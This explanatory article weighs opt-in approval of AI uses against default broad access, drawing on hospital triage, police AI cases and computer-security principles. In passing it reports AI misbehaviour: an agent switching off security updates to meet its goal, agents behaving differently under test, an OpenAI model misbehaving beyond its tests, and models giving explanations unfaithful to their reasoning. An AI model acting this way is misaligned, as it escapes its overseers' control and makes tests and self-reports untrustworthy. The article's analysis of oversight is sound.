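# Opt-in domain access for AI systems versus default broad deployment

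## What is opt-in access for an AI system?

Opt-in access is a policy an organisation can adopt when it acquires an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It bars the system from each setting and task until someone with the authority has approved its use there. The opposite policy, default access, lets staff use the system anywhere the organisation has not expressly excluded. Many organisations choose a policy between the two. The choice became harder once suppliers began to sell general-purpose AI, which will attempt any task a person can describe.

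Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose assistant to help doctors draft letters to patients more quickly. Before signing the contract, the managers compare its letters with ones that doctors wrote and check how the supplier stores patient data. Weeks later, a nurse in the emergency department pastes in the notes of eleven waiting patients and asks which of them a doctor should see first. The assistant quickly returns a ranked list, and colleagues who notice the speed start doing the same. Nobody approved this use, and nothing prevented it because the same text box takes both requests.

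The case is invented, but similar products and habits exist. *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for hospitals that has templates for clinical letters and discharge summaries and also helps clinicians reason about a particular patient's condition. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what 357 physicians wrote about their use of AI in a survey from the winter of 2023–24. One physician used ChatGPT to turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could follow. Another entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and got back a list of possible diagnoses. Most of the tools the physicians described were general-purpose and used through personal accounts, and their employers had not approved either kind of use.

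A doctor can correct a draft letter before it goes out, but triage, the ranking of emergency patients by urgency, leaves less room for correction. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026) points out that rating urgency too low leaves an urgent patient waiting, while rating it too high uses scarce staff and beds on someone who could have waited. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the nurse's question. They gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the notes of two children at a time, drawn from 228,104 emergency visits, and asked which child was the more urgent case. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and did better when the children differed more in urgency. Larger and newer models may well do better. The hospital tested only letters, so it has no comparable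 figure for triage.

### The parts of a domain

A domain is the setting in which an organisation lets people use an AI system, the tasks they can use it for, and the authority the system has there. Changing any of these creates a new domain, which needs its own decision under opt-in access.

The nurse changed the task. European law can treat such a change as decisive even when the software stays exactly the same. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, as Petersson and colleagues explain, software intended for diagnosis or treatment must pass a conformity assessment before clinical use, and ChatGPT had not passed one. Using it for administrative work was lawful, though subject to the health system's own rules. (The regulation turns on a product's "intended purpose", the use that its supplier states for it.)

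An AI tool can be more accurate in one hospital than in another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluated a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. It measured accuracy as the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. That chance ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so the tool got the order wrong in about 8 to 18 of every hundred such pairs. The study advised each institution to run its own validation. Good results at one hospital are some evidence about another, but on these figures they are a weak substitute for local testing.

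Authority is what the system may do with its answer. Software that shows the nurse a ranked list has much less authority than software that reorders the waiting list by itself, because the nurse can ignore the ranked list. Authority matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe how an agent with the same model, tools and computer could handle the same request at five levels of autonomy. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked. At the middle level, the agent drafts the plan, carries it out and consults the user along the way. At the highest level, the user only observes.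 Since the agent's abilities are the same throughout, Feng and colleagues conclude that its autonomy is a design decision and need not grow with its capability.

They also distinguish how closely a person supervises an agent from what the agent can access. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little harm, while one with many tools may stop to ask before every step. An approval therefore has to specify both which tools the agent can use and how closely a person supervises it.

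Engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil draw a similar line for practical use. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate an agent once for what it can do and again for what the company allows it to do. The company may allow no more than the capability rating supports, and it may allow much less. They compare agents to employees, who can often do a task but still need someone's sign-off. What the company allows depends largely on whether people can undo the agent's actions. They can reverse a change to stored program code, for example, but not a command already sent to an industrial chemical process. Car makers and their regulators reached much the same three-part scheme earlier. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) summarises levels of driving automation as depending on the environment the system is restricted to (its "operational design domain"),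 the driving tasks it performs, and the degree of human oversight.

### The policies between opt-in and default access

Opt-in access works by allowlist, meaning the organisation lists what it permits and refuses everything else. Default access works by denylist, so the organisation permits everything except what it lists. In the purest form of default access, the list is empty.

Two intermediate policies are common. An organisation can open the system to all uses except those on a serious, maintained list of exclusions, or it can require approval only for uses above some risk threshold. The policies would apply to the hospital as follows.

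| Policy | Drafting letters | Asking which patient to see first | A use nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default access, no exclusions | Open | Open | Open |
| Default access with exclusions | Open | Closed, if the hospital listed triage beforehand | Open |
| Approval above a risk threshold | Open without review | Closed until approval, if someone rates it as high-risk | Depends on the rating |
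| Opt-in access | Open after approval | Closed until approval | Closed until approval |

The policies differ mostly in the last column. A denylist protects the emergency department only if a manager thinks of triage before a nurse does. A risk threshold needs less foresight, but somebody has to rate the use, and the person best placed to do so is often the one who wants to proceed. The nurse might in good faith see the question as a request to summarise eleven sets of notes. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes the judgement this leaves to individuals, with each clinician assessing whether there is evidence that a language model is safe and effective for the problem at hand. Under default access, that may be the only assessment anyone makes.

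A weakness of opt-in access is that it depends on how broadly the approver defines the domain. If the hospital had approved the assistant for "clinical support" instead of "drafting letters to patients", the nurse could fairly claim to have permission.

The hospital in the example approved one use and said nothing about others, so it ended up with default access without choosing it. This seems to be common. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reported a survey by Imprivata in which nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations at least sometimes deployed AI tools without formal IT approval. Imprivata sells security, so it has an interest in the finding.

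Medicine has long had a mixed policy in which a regulator approves a drug for a stated condition and doctors may then prescribe it for others, a practice known as off-label prescribing. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) place doctors' unapproved use of AI in the same tradition and argue that doctors are adopting these tools faster than health systems can evaluate them. The comparison fits the invented hospital better than it fits the Swedish physicians. The hospital had reviewed its assistant for one use, much as an off-label drug has passed review for at least one condition, but the physicians used ChatGPT, which had passed no medical review.

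### Why general-purpose AI made the question harder

Until recently, much of the boundary on what an AI system could be used for was built into the product. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace the difference between task-specific and general-purpose AI to how developers build them. For task-specific AI, developers start with a task and collect examples that pair an input with the correct answer. They then train a system to reproduce those answers, hoping it will also be right about new inputs. A sepsis predictor made this way takes in patient data and outputs a risk score. It cannot write a letter, and giving it another task usually means building another system.

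Developers of general-purpose AI start with no such task. They train a model to predict missing words or the next word in a huge amount of text, and the model forms an internal representation of language that is useful for many tasks. Later training can improve the model at some of these tasks without removing its ability to do the others. Wang and colleagues state that a general-purpose model remains one even after a developer tunes it for a particular kind of prediction. An assistant adapted for hospitals will therefore still attempt many tasks, including triage and probably payroll.

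The difference extends to testing. A developer of task-specific AI knows roughly what inputs the system will receive in use, so they can hold back some of the examples, run the system on them and count the errors. A general-purpose model has no single task to score and no bounded range of inputs, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning instead. According to Wang and colleagues, the link between those scores and performance on a specific real-world task is often tenuous. Results can also change with how a user words a request or how a company adapts the model.

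Any limit on the nurse's question therefore has to come from something outside the model, such as a staff rule, a contract term or software that screens requests. Suppliers train their models to refuse some requests, but the refusals they build in for all customers cannot reflect what one hospital's managers have approved.

The design of a sepsis predictor fixed its task but not its setting, which is why the results from four health systems could differ as they did. It also left open whether an alert should merely inform a doctor or trigger treatment. Organisations therefore always had reason to approve the setting and the use of alerts separately, and with general-purpose AI they have reason to approve each task separately too. Wang and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate applications and their consequences, and to use technical properties of models, such as the computing power used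 in training, only as a last resort. The same reasoning applies to a single hospital, because the question of whether a model is safe has no useful general answer when the same model drafts letters and ranks patients.

### The origin of the idea in computer security

Computer scientists were debating permission and exclusion half a century ago, when many people had begun sharing a single computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for protecting stored information, two of which underlie opt-in access.

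Saltzer and Schroeder called one of their design principles "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to a suggestion that E. Glaser made in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Access is denied at first, and the designer then identifies the conditions for granting it. They gave two reasons for this. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some items, and it is safer if those items stay closed. Second, a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should have access and who soon complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the hospital left letters off an allowlist by mistake, it would hear from the doctors that morning, but if it left triage off a denylist, it might not find out until a patient came to harm. *A Contemporary Look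 at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

The other principle, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. It is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interfere with one another, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. An assistant that drafts letters, for example, would have access to the relevant part of a patient's record but would not be able to alter the waiting list. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that broke one deserved a careful second look.

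Thirty years later, the firewall designer Marcus Ranum made the case much more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), which put "default permit" at the top of the list. Early network managers had secured their internet connections by blocking a few services known to be risky, such as remote login and file transfer, and allowing everything else. Each time someone found a weakness in a service that wasn't blocked, the managers had to decide whether to block it before an attacker arrived. Ranum objected that this commits the defender to an endless race, in which anything the defender does not yet know about can do harm.

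The next idea on the list was "enumerating badness", the attempt to keep a complete denylist. A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications installed. Ranum argued that allowing only those 30 would be less work than listing every virus, and would also stop viruses that nobody had yet identified. When managers protested that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list the legitimate programs, Ranum asked how they could run a network without knowing what it was doing. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a blog post about the essay, was slightly less strict, accepting denylists for spot fixes but never as the main defence. It also reported that Microsoft's change to "off by default", which began with Windows Server 2003, was working well.

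The arithmetic needs care when applied to AI, because it depends on a short list of good things and a long list of bad, hostile ones. A hospital that wants an assistant for six purposes is in Ranum's position, but a research group whose members find a new use every day is not. Most of the uses missing from the group's list would be harmless or valuable, which nobody could have said of an unknown program on Ranum's computer. The point about unnoticed mistakes applies to AI more readily, since it does not depend on the length of either list.

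### Where a system may work and who may use it

Terms inherited from computer security can also mislead. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a "domain" is the set of objects that a given user or program can currently access, and an "access control list" names those with permission to access a given object. Both terms depend on who is requesting access, whereas a domain for AI is defined by where the work takes place, what it consists of and how much the system may do.

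Hospital software has many ways to control who can use it. OpenAI lists role-based access controls and central management of user accounts among the features of its healthcare product. OpenAI says on a help page that non-clinical staff may also use the product, for instance to draft forms and letters. Account controls can determine whether a ward clerk can use the system, but by themselves they do not determine whether someone with an account may ask about triage.

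The nurse in the example had a valid login and was professionally qualified to decide which patient should go first, so a check on users would have allowed this use. Nobody had examined whether the assistant should have a part in that decision. A hospital may want to control both tasks and users, approving the assistant for letters and then giving accounts only to staff who have had some training. But giving accounts only to forty senior nurses is still default access if the hospital sets no limit on the tasks.

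## Why keep a system out until it is approved?

Opt-in access makes people wait for a tool that might help them, and its supporters give four reasons for this. First, an organisation can test a system properly only against a defined task. Second, it can demand evidence more easily before its staff and budgets depend on the system. Third, some harms are permanent, while a delayed benefit is usually still a benefit. Fourth, approval makes a named person responsible for how the system is used.

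### Testing against a fixed task

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, set out the argument from measurement in detail. They write about policing, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty, but they expect the same problems in other public services. They start from four properties that official guidance on AI commonly covers: accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. Developers of a narrow tool, the paper's term for task-specific AI, do much of the checking as they build it.

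A tool that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime has a fixed task, so its developers can count its errors on past cases with known outcomes. They can repeat the count by ethnic group or sex to see who bears more of the errors. They can also change one input at a time, such as the offender's age, to see which ones affect the score. Because the tool produces only a score, it is fairly clear where its part ends and the officer's decision begins. Narrow tools also take scarce data and specialist staff to build, which has kept them few enough for auditors and researchers to follow.

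A police force might ask a general-purpose model to summarise all the force's records on a family for a child protection team. There is no single correct summary to compare the result with, and it could omit the one report that mattered even if every sentence were true. Bias would show up in the wording, for instance if the model called one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". Somebody would have to read a great many summaries closely to notice, and the supplier might then change the model. The model will explain its answer on request, but Relins and Birks cite experiments in which the reasons models gave did not match what had produced their answers. The officer receives a finished and fluent analysis, which is harder to question than a score. Relins and Birks also cite a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in which methods that made the models more persuasive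 also made them less accurate.

Official guidance usually offers two remedies, expert evaluation and human sign-off, and Relins and Birks think neither works here. Experts need agreed criteria, established methods and earlier findings to draw on, and they argue that general-purpose AI has none of these. Human sign-off fails because an officer can only check the family summary properly by reading the reports behind it, which is the work the force hoped to avoid.

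### What task-specific tests have found

This argument is sound for a general-purpose model as a whole, but a single use of the model is easier to test than the argument implies. The researchers who tested GPT-5-mini on emergency triage, for example, could score its answers because they had fixed the question beforehand.

Relins and Birks, who made the policing argument, ran a test of this kind in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026). They adapted a small general-purpose model to search 2,977 incident logs from a British police force for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They ran it five times on each passage because it often gave different answers to the same text. A reviewer then checked 250 passages, and Relins and Birks used the errors to correct the totals. The model had found signs of homelessness in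 9.7% of incidents, and the corrected figure was 2.9%. Its mistakes included counting people who were only staying in a hotel or hospital. For mental ill health, the correction was smaller, from 29.4% to 22.9%. When the model found no sign of a problem, the reviewer agreed more than 96% of the time.

After measuring their model's accuracy, Relins and Birks conclude that the corrected totals are defensible as estimates for a whole population, but that nobody should rely on a single label to decide what to do about a particular person. Their model was small enough to run on one graphics card in a secure research facility, and today's best models may well make fewer errors.

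Researchers can test for bias in a similar way. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, changed the race and gender of people in police narratives from Boston and compared the models' labels. The changes had very little effect beyond what chance would produce. But the test covered only labels, so it cannot rule out bias in the wording of summaries.

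Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, came closer to scoring free text. They had four AI systems describe 27 recordings from British officers' body-worn cameras, then checked each event in the descriptions against the recording. The recordings did not support 13.6% of the events described by the best system and 29.5% of those described by the worst. The systems also attributed between 27.7% and 47.6% of remarks to the wrong speaker, for example by giving an officer's words to a member of the public. The sample was small and came mostly from news outlets. Another AI model did most of the checking, though it agreed with human reviewers on 96 events out of 100. Even so, the study shows that researchers can score an important part of an open-ended description once they have decided what to look for. Their scores would not reveal misleading emphasis, or the omission of anything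 outside the 16 types of event on their list.

In each of these tests, the researchers made a general-purpose model measurable by fixing its task. Relins and Birks want the rules to treat any product built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task. The tests suggest that the task matters at least as much as the underlying model. If so, the measurement argument directly supports opt-in access, since approval for one domain gives evaluators something specific to test. It gives much less support to the view that nobody can yet assess any use of these models. However, the tests don't help explain the models' outputs, and they took a lot of skilled labour.

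The strength of the objection to human sign-off also varies with the task. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check a draft letter largely from memory. The systems that Mustafa and Husain tested timestamp every event, so an officer could jump to the relevant seconds of video instead of watching all of it. This check would catch an invented event but not an omitted one. Mustafa and Husain did not measure how long such checking takes, and they warn that it may shift the work of review without reducing it. An organisation could measure the checking time in a trial before approving the use.

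### Narrow tools first, and a pause

Relins and Birks recommend that police use a narrow tool wherever one could do the job and the data and expertise to build it are available. Otherwise, the force should document why it needs a general-purpose tool. They accept that forces will often need one, because the training data for a narrow tool may not exist or the cost may be too high.

Relins and Birks also want the police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have evaluation methods for particular police tasks and enough findings to describe how the models behave in them. An independent national body would decide when the evidence was sufficient. It could later suspend an approval, and could require new tests when a supplier changed the model. Relins and Birks expect the police to adopt the technology and do not argue for rejecting it.

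The pause is hard to reconcile with their claim that each deployment must generate its own evidence under operational conditions, because it could not do so if operational use had to wait for that evidence. One possible solution is to test a model on old records, as they did in their study of incident logs. That study used three months of records, so the model's mistakes affected nobody, but it still produced error rates for real police work. A force could also run a model alongside its staff without showing them the answers. Neither method shows how officers would behave once they relied on the tool, so some evidence would still have to come from limited live use.

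Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, take a milder view. They list 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years and 17 risks of doing so. They expect agreed good practice to reduce many of these risks. This task-by-task approach is closer to opt-in access than a general pause is. For example, a force could approve a tool that answers officers' questions about police policy but keep out one that writes witness statements.

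A narrow task makes it possible to test a tool, but someone still has to insist on the test, so a preference for narrow tools is not enough. Mustafa and Husain describe KnifeHunter, a narrow tool that matches a photograph of a seized knife to a catalogue. Its test score for ranking the right entries highly fell from 86.5 out of 100 on moderately difficult photographs to 65.3 on hard ones, many of which came from real investigations. British forces already use the tool, although nobody has measured its accuracy in the field.

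### Before staff depend on the system

A system is harder to reject after it has been adopted, because many people have reasons to resist evidence against it once a force has paid for it, officers have come to rely on it, and ministers have promised savings. Relins and Birks therefore want the evidence to come before adoption.

Some of those promises already exist in Britain. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported in June that a new national AI hub could free 3,000 officers for frontline work. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology in November. Its announcement, *New inquiry* (2026), notes that police already use AI to triage non-emergency calls and take notes, and that the government wants "more rapid deployment" of new technology.

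Facial recognition shows what can happen when evidence about a system arrives after it is already in use. British police have been able to search a national database of custody photographs by face since 2014. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The chiefs raised the confidence score required for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, did not hear of the bias until late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory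 facial recognition technology report* (2025).

If the police had required this test before adopting the system, no force would yet have come to expect the extra leads. The Home Office says that trained officers review every match, and forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Still, the chiefs' knowledge of this narrow tool's bias helped little because there was no rule, agreed beforehand, on what result would stop the searches.

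Organisations do sometimes withdraw a tool quickly. West Midlands Police suspended Microsoft's Copilot assistant after it supplied false information for a report on football supporters, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). But the force was facing a public scandal, whereas the facial recognition findings were not yet public when the chiefs gave way. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest a bad test result may not be enough to remove a tool people rely on.

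### Harms that last

The Copilot error also illustrates the argument from asymmetry. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the false claim helped to justify a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match in Birmingham. The force later apologised, but the match was already over. Waiting longer to use Copilot for this work would have delayed some savings in staff time, but the force could still have made most of them later.

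Calder and colleagues describe a more serious possibility, in which a model adds something to a witness statement that makes a weak case look strong enough for a charge. Correcting the statement afterwards would not undo the months a person had spent under that charge. An addition could also ruin a strong case if the defence found it and used it to cast doubt on the witness.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long London trial of police cameras in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video. Officers said that prosecutors and investigators often could not view it. A tool that arrives after the verdict does not help a defendant whom a few minutes of unwatched video would have cleared.

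In the incident logs, the model marked 361 incidents as showing strong evidence of mental ill health, and the control room had not flagged 220 of them. Relins and Birks reviewed 57 labels of this type and found no errors. Some flags may reflect information from outside the logs, but keeping the model out would leave a poor record in place.

The asymmetry is therefore strongest where nobody can undo the action and people can manage without the tool for a while. It weakens, and may reverse, where people are already being harmed because they lack the tool.

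### A person who answers for the use

An approval records who allowed a use, for what purpose and on what evidence. Without that record, the people in charge may not know about the use. According to Computing, the chief constable of West Midlands Police repeatedly denied to parliament that AI had played any part in the ban, then admitted the Copilot error in a letter to MPs.

Investigators can still try to hold people responsible afterwards. In August 2026 the IOPC (2026), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member over the ban. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog is also examining whether senior officers made sure the briefing was accurate. These are allegations, and disciplinary proceedings may not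 follow.

Requiring approval could have made someone responsible, before the match, for asking whether Copilot should supply facts for intelligence briefings and who would check them. This helps only if that person knows enough to ask and has the power to refuse. If a manager signs every request without reading it, the organisation has someone to blame but is no better protected.

### The agencies' rule for agents

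Responsibility is harder to trace with agents, because one agent may pass parts of a job to others and leave the records scattered among them. This is one reason for the unusually strict advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published on 1 May with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

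The agencies give five groups of reasons:

- **Privilege:** an agent may have more permissions than its job needs, and an attacker who takes it over gets them all.
- **Design and configuration:** an organisation may connect an agent to insecure components, or check its permissions only once, when it starts.
- **Behaviour:** an agent may pursue its goal in a way nobody intended, for example by turning off security updates because it has instructions to keep a system running.
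- **Structure:** an error in one agent or tool can spread to the others connected to it.
- **Accountability:** people may be unable to work out afterwards which part of the system caused a mistake.

The agencies also argue that agents' security is hard to measure. Existing tests can give different results after small changes in wording, and they reproduce only some of the conditions of real use. An agent may also behave differently during a test. Until tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An organisation can begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access as evidence comes in. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task could be reduced or dropped, since that may be safer than giving it to an agent.

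The advice carries weight because agencies in five countries agreed on it, but it is based on expert judgement. The agencies illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and give no figures for how often agents go wrong or how much the rule would help.

### Who decides what is low-risk?

The agencies leave each organisation to judge which tasks are low-risk. Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can do this reliably by looking at the task alone. Summarising an incident report seems routine, but a supervisor may use the summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Sorting incoming reports may seem routine too, but the software may repeatedly put one type of crime, and its victims, at the bottom of the list. In both cases the stakes depend on how the output is used. Calder and colleagues describe how text that a model produces during an investigation can likewise influence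 the decision to charge and then the trial.

This objection applies most strongly to policies that require approval only above a risk threshold, because a use that looks minor at the start may never get a review. It also applies to opt-in access, but less so. A force that approves "summarising incident reports" has at least examined the task, but it may not have considered how a supervisor will use the summaries. Since a domain includes the system's authority, the approver can state which decisions may rely on the output and require a new approval if that changes.

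Relins and Birks also warn that if every officer uses AI for small tasks, the combined effect on what a force knows and how it makes decisions could be large, even if each use looks harmless. Approving each use separately does not address this. They suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes, which would end the argument over thresholds but could put a tool that tidies meeting minutes through the same review as one that drafts witness statements. A force could instead review its approvals together from time to time and check how many of its records AI now drafts.

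## Why open access by default?

Default access puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a system. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, has long argued for a similar rule in public policy, called "permissionless innovation". In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he describes it as freedom applied to technology and business, and contrasts it with a precautionary approach in which innovators must keep asking "mother, may I". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should address particular abuses. For an organisation, that would mean default access with a short list of exclusions.

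Thierer mainly discusses what governments should let companies do, and the argument does not fully apply to what an employer should let its staff do. A hospital has more reason to check first than a government does, because it is usually liable for what its nurses do at work, while a government is not usually liable for a start-up it chose not to restrict. The hospital's caution also does less harm to society than a national ban would, because other hospitals can keep experimenting and it can copy whatever works, though this only helps if some of them are less cautious.

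### Learning from gradual release

AI developers have their own version of the argument, which they call iterative deployment. They release a system in stages, watch how people use it, and apply what they learn to the next one. OpenAI once withheld a language model, GPT-2, for fear of malicious use, but later decided this was too cautious given what the model could do. The company says gradual release helps it understand safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people have the benefits, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The reasoning depends on AI improving through a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. Lessons from one system might not apply to the next if the next were suddenly far more capable.

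OpenAI restated the argument in July 2026, after some of its staff had tried a model that can work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

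This is a problem for anyone who expects a review to settle whether a system is safe. It is weaker evidence for default access, because OpenAI gave the model to a limited group, monitored them and could stop. A hospital that opens an assistant to all its staff and keeps no record of their requests takes the risk of a release without learning much from it. Even a record would show managers only that a nurse had asked about eleven patients. Somebody would have to follow up those patients to find out whether the ranking was any good, and the supplier, which is best placed to correct the model, would probably never hear the results.

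### Uses that only the users find

Nobody knows in advance everything that a general-purpose tool is good for. A committee can consider the tasks it has heard of, but the people doing the work know which form takes an hour every Friday and which letters patients call about because they can't understand them. They can also try an idea in a minute, without a budget or a developer. One of the Swedish physicians mentioned earlier was using ChatGPT to turn radiology reports into plain letters, a use that a hospital buying an assistant for discharge summaries might never have considered.

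Opt-in access also discourages small uses, however safe they are. If an application takes an hour to write and the use would save one person five minutes a week, the applicant would need twelve weeks to recover the time, and most people wouldn't bother. A large organisation could have hundreds of uses like this, worth more in total than the few ambitious projects that reach a committee. A broad approval, such as one for all drafting that the author will check, would allow many of them, but the policy comes closer to default access as approvals get broader.

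Open experimentation spreads bad uses the same way it spreads good ones, because a user who tries something learns only whether it seems to work. That is enough when mistakes are obvious, as in a clumsy letter, but not when a wrong answer looks right. The police model that overcounted homelessness would probably have impressed an officer who tried it on a few logs. In the invented hospital, the nurse's colleagues copied the triage question because it was fast, and speed was the only result they could see.

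To compare the benefits and harms of open access, an organisation could open an assistant to every task in some departments and allow only listed tasks in others. It could then count the new uses that people kept and the errors that reached a patient or customer in each group. Comparing open organisations with restrictive ones would be less reliable, since those that open their tools to everyone may also have keener staff or lower-risk work.

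### The people harmed by waiting

A patient injured by an approved AI tool can be identified and may sue, but patients whose illnesses are missed while a hospital takes six months to approve a tool that would have caught them don't know that it could have helped. Nobody records them as victims of the delay, so even an accurate count of the harm from AI can leave out most of the harm from doing without it. Thierer made a related point to a House subcommittee, warning that overlapping rules from Europe and American states would hurt citizens as well as developers.

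A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 gives some idea of how large the loss could be. It tested MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients in steps. Most medical AI models examine all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, but MAI-DxO decides what to ask, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

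*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which a single language model plays five doctors with different jobs. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth argues for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

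To test the system, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each began with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model held the full case file and released a finding only when the system or a physician asked for it. If they ordered a test not reported in the journal, this model made up a result that fitted the rest of the case, because replying "not available" would have been a hint. A third model scored the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. The researchers counted four or more as correct, reasoning that the patient's treatment would be much the same.

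EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results from *Science*. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the journal cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The emergency result is probably more relevant to an ordinary hospital, where few patients have illnesses unusual enough to appear in a medical journal.

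### What a simulated case leaves out

In the simulation, the patient's history was accurate, written in clinical language and available to anyone who asked the right question. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out what embarrasses them, and someone has to physically examine them. Every journal case also had a diagnosis to find, so the score doesn't measure how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests.

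The comparison with physicians has limits too. Microsoft compared its system only with generalists working alone, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, whereas patients with such difficult illnesses usually see specialists or teams of doctors. Microsoft also did not measure treatment or patients' health. It plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date.

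A high score for the final diagnosis can also hide weakness in earlier steps. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes an April study by Arya Rao and colleagues that examined how language models reason through a case. The models were accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors rely on that list at the start of a visit to avoid overlooking something dangerous.

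Even so, the gap is large. If real conditions halved the advantage on emergency cases, the system would still correctly diagnose about 16 more of them in every hundred. Those extra correct diagnoses would help patients only if doctors acted on them, but a hospital that ignored a difference of that size would also be taking a serious risk.

The study most directly shows the harm of slow approval. MAI-DxO has one defined task, so a hospital could approve it without opening any other domain. The case for default access depends more on how much diagnostic ability general-purpose models already have, and the evidence on this favours default access. Сизов reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the panel and 79.9% with it. The panel mainly reduced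 the estimated cost per case, from $7,850 to $2,397. A hospital that buys a general assistant for letters may therefore already own a capable diagnostic aid and be keeping it switched off. But o3 reached 78.6% by asking questions and ordering tests step by step, so a doctor who only pastes in the notes to hand could get a worse answer.

### What approvers get blamed for

An approver may face an inquiry for letting in a harmful tool but rarely hears about keeping out a useful one. Critics of drug regulators have long argued that this makes officials too cautious, and a hospital committee would have the same incentive. It could keep asking for more studies even when patients would, on balance, be better off with the tool now. Under default access, no committee could cause this delay. A refusal may not even keep the tool out, since some staff will use AI despite a ban.

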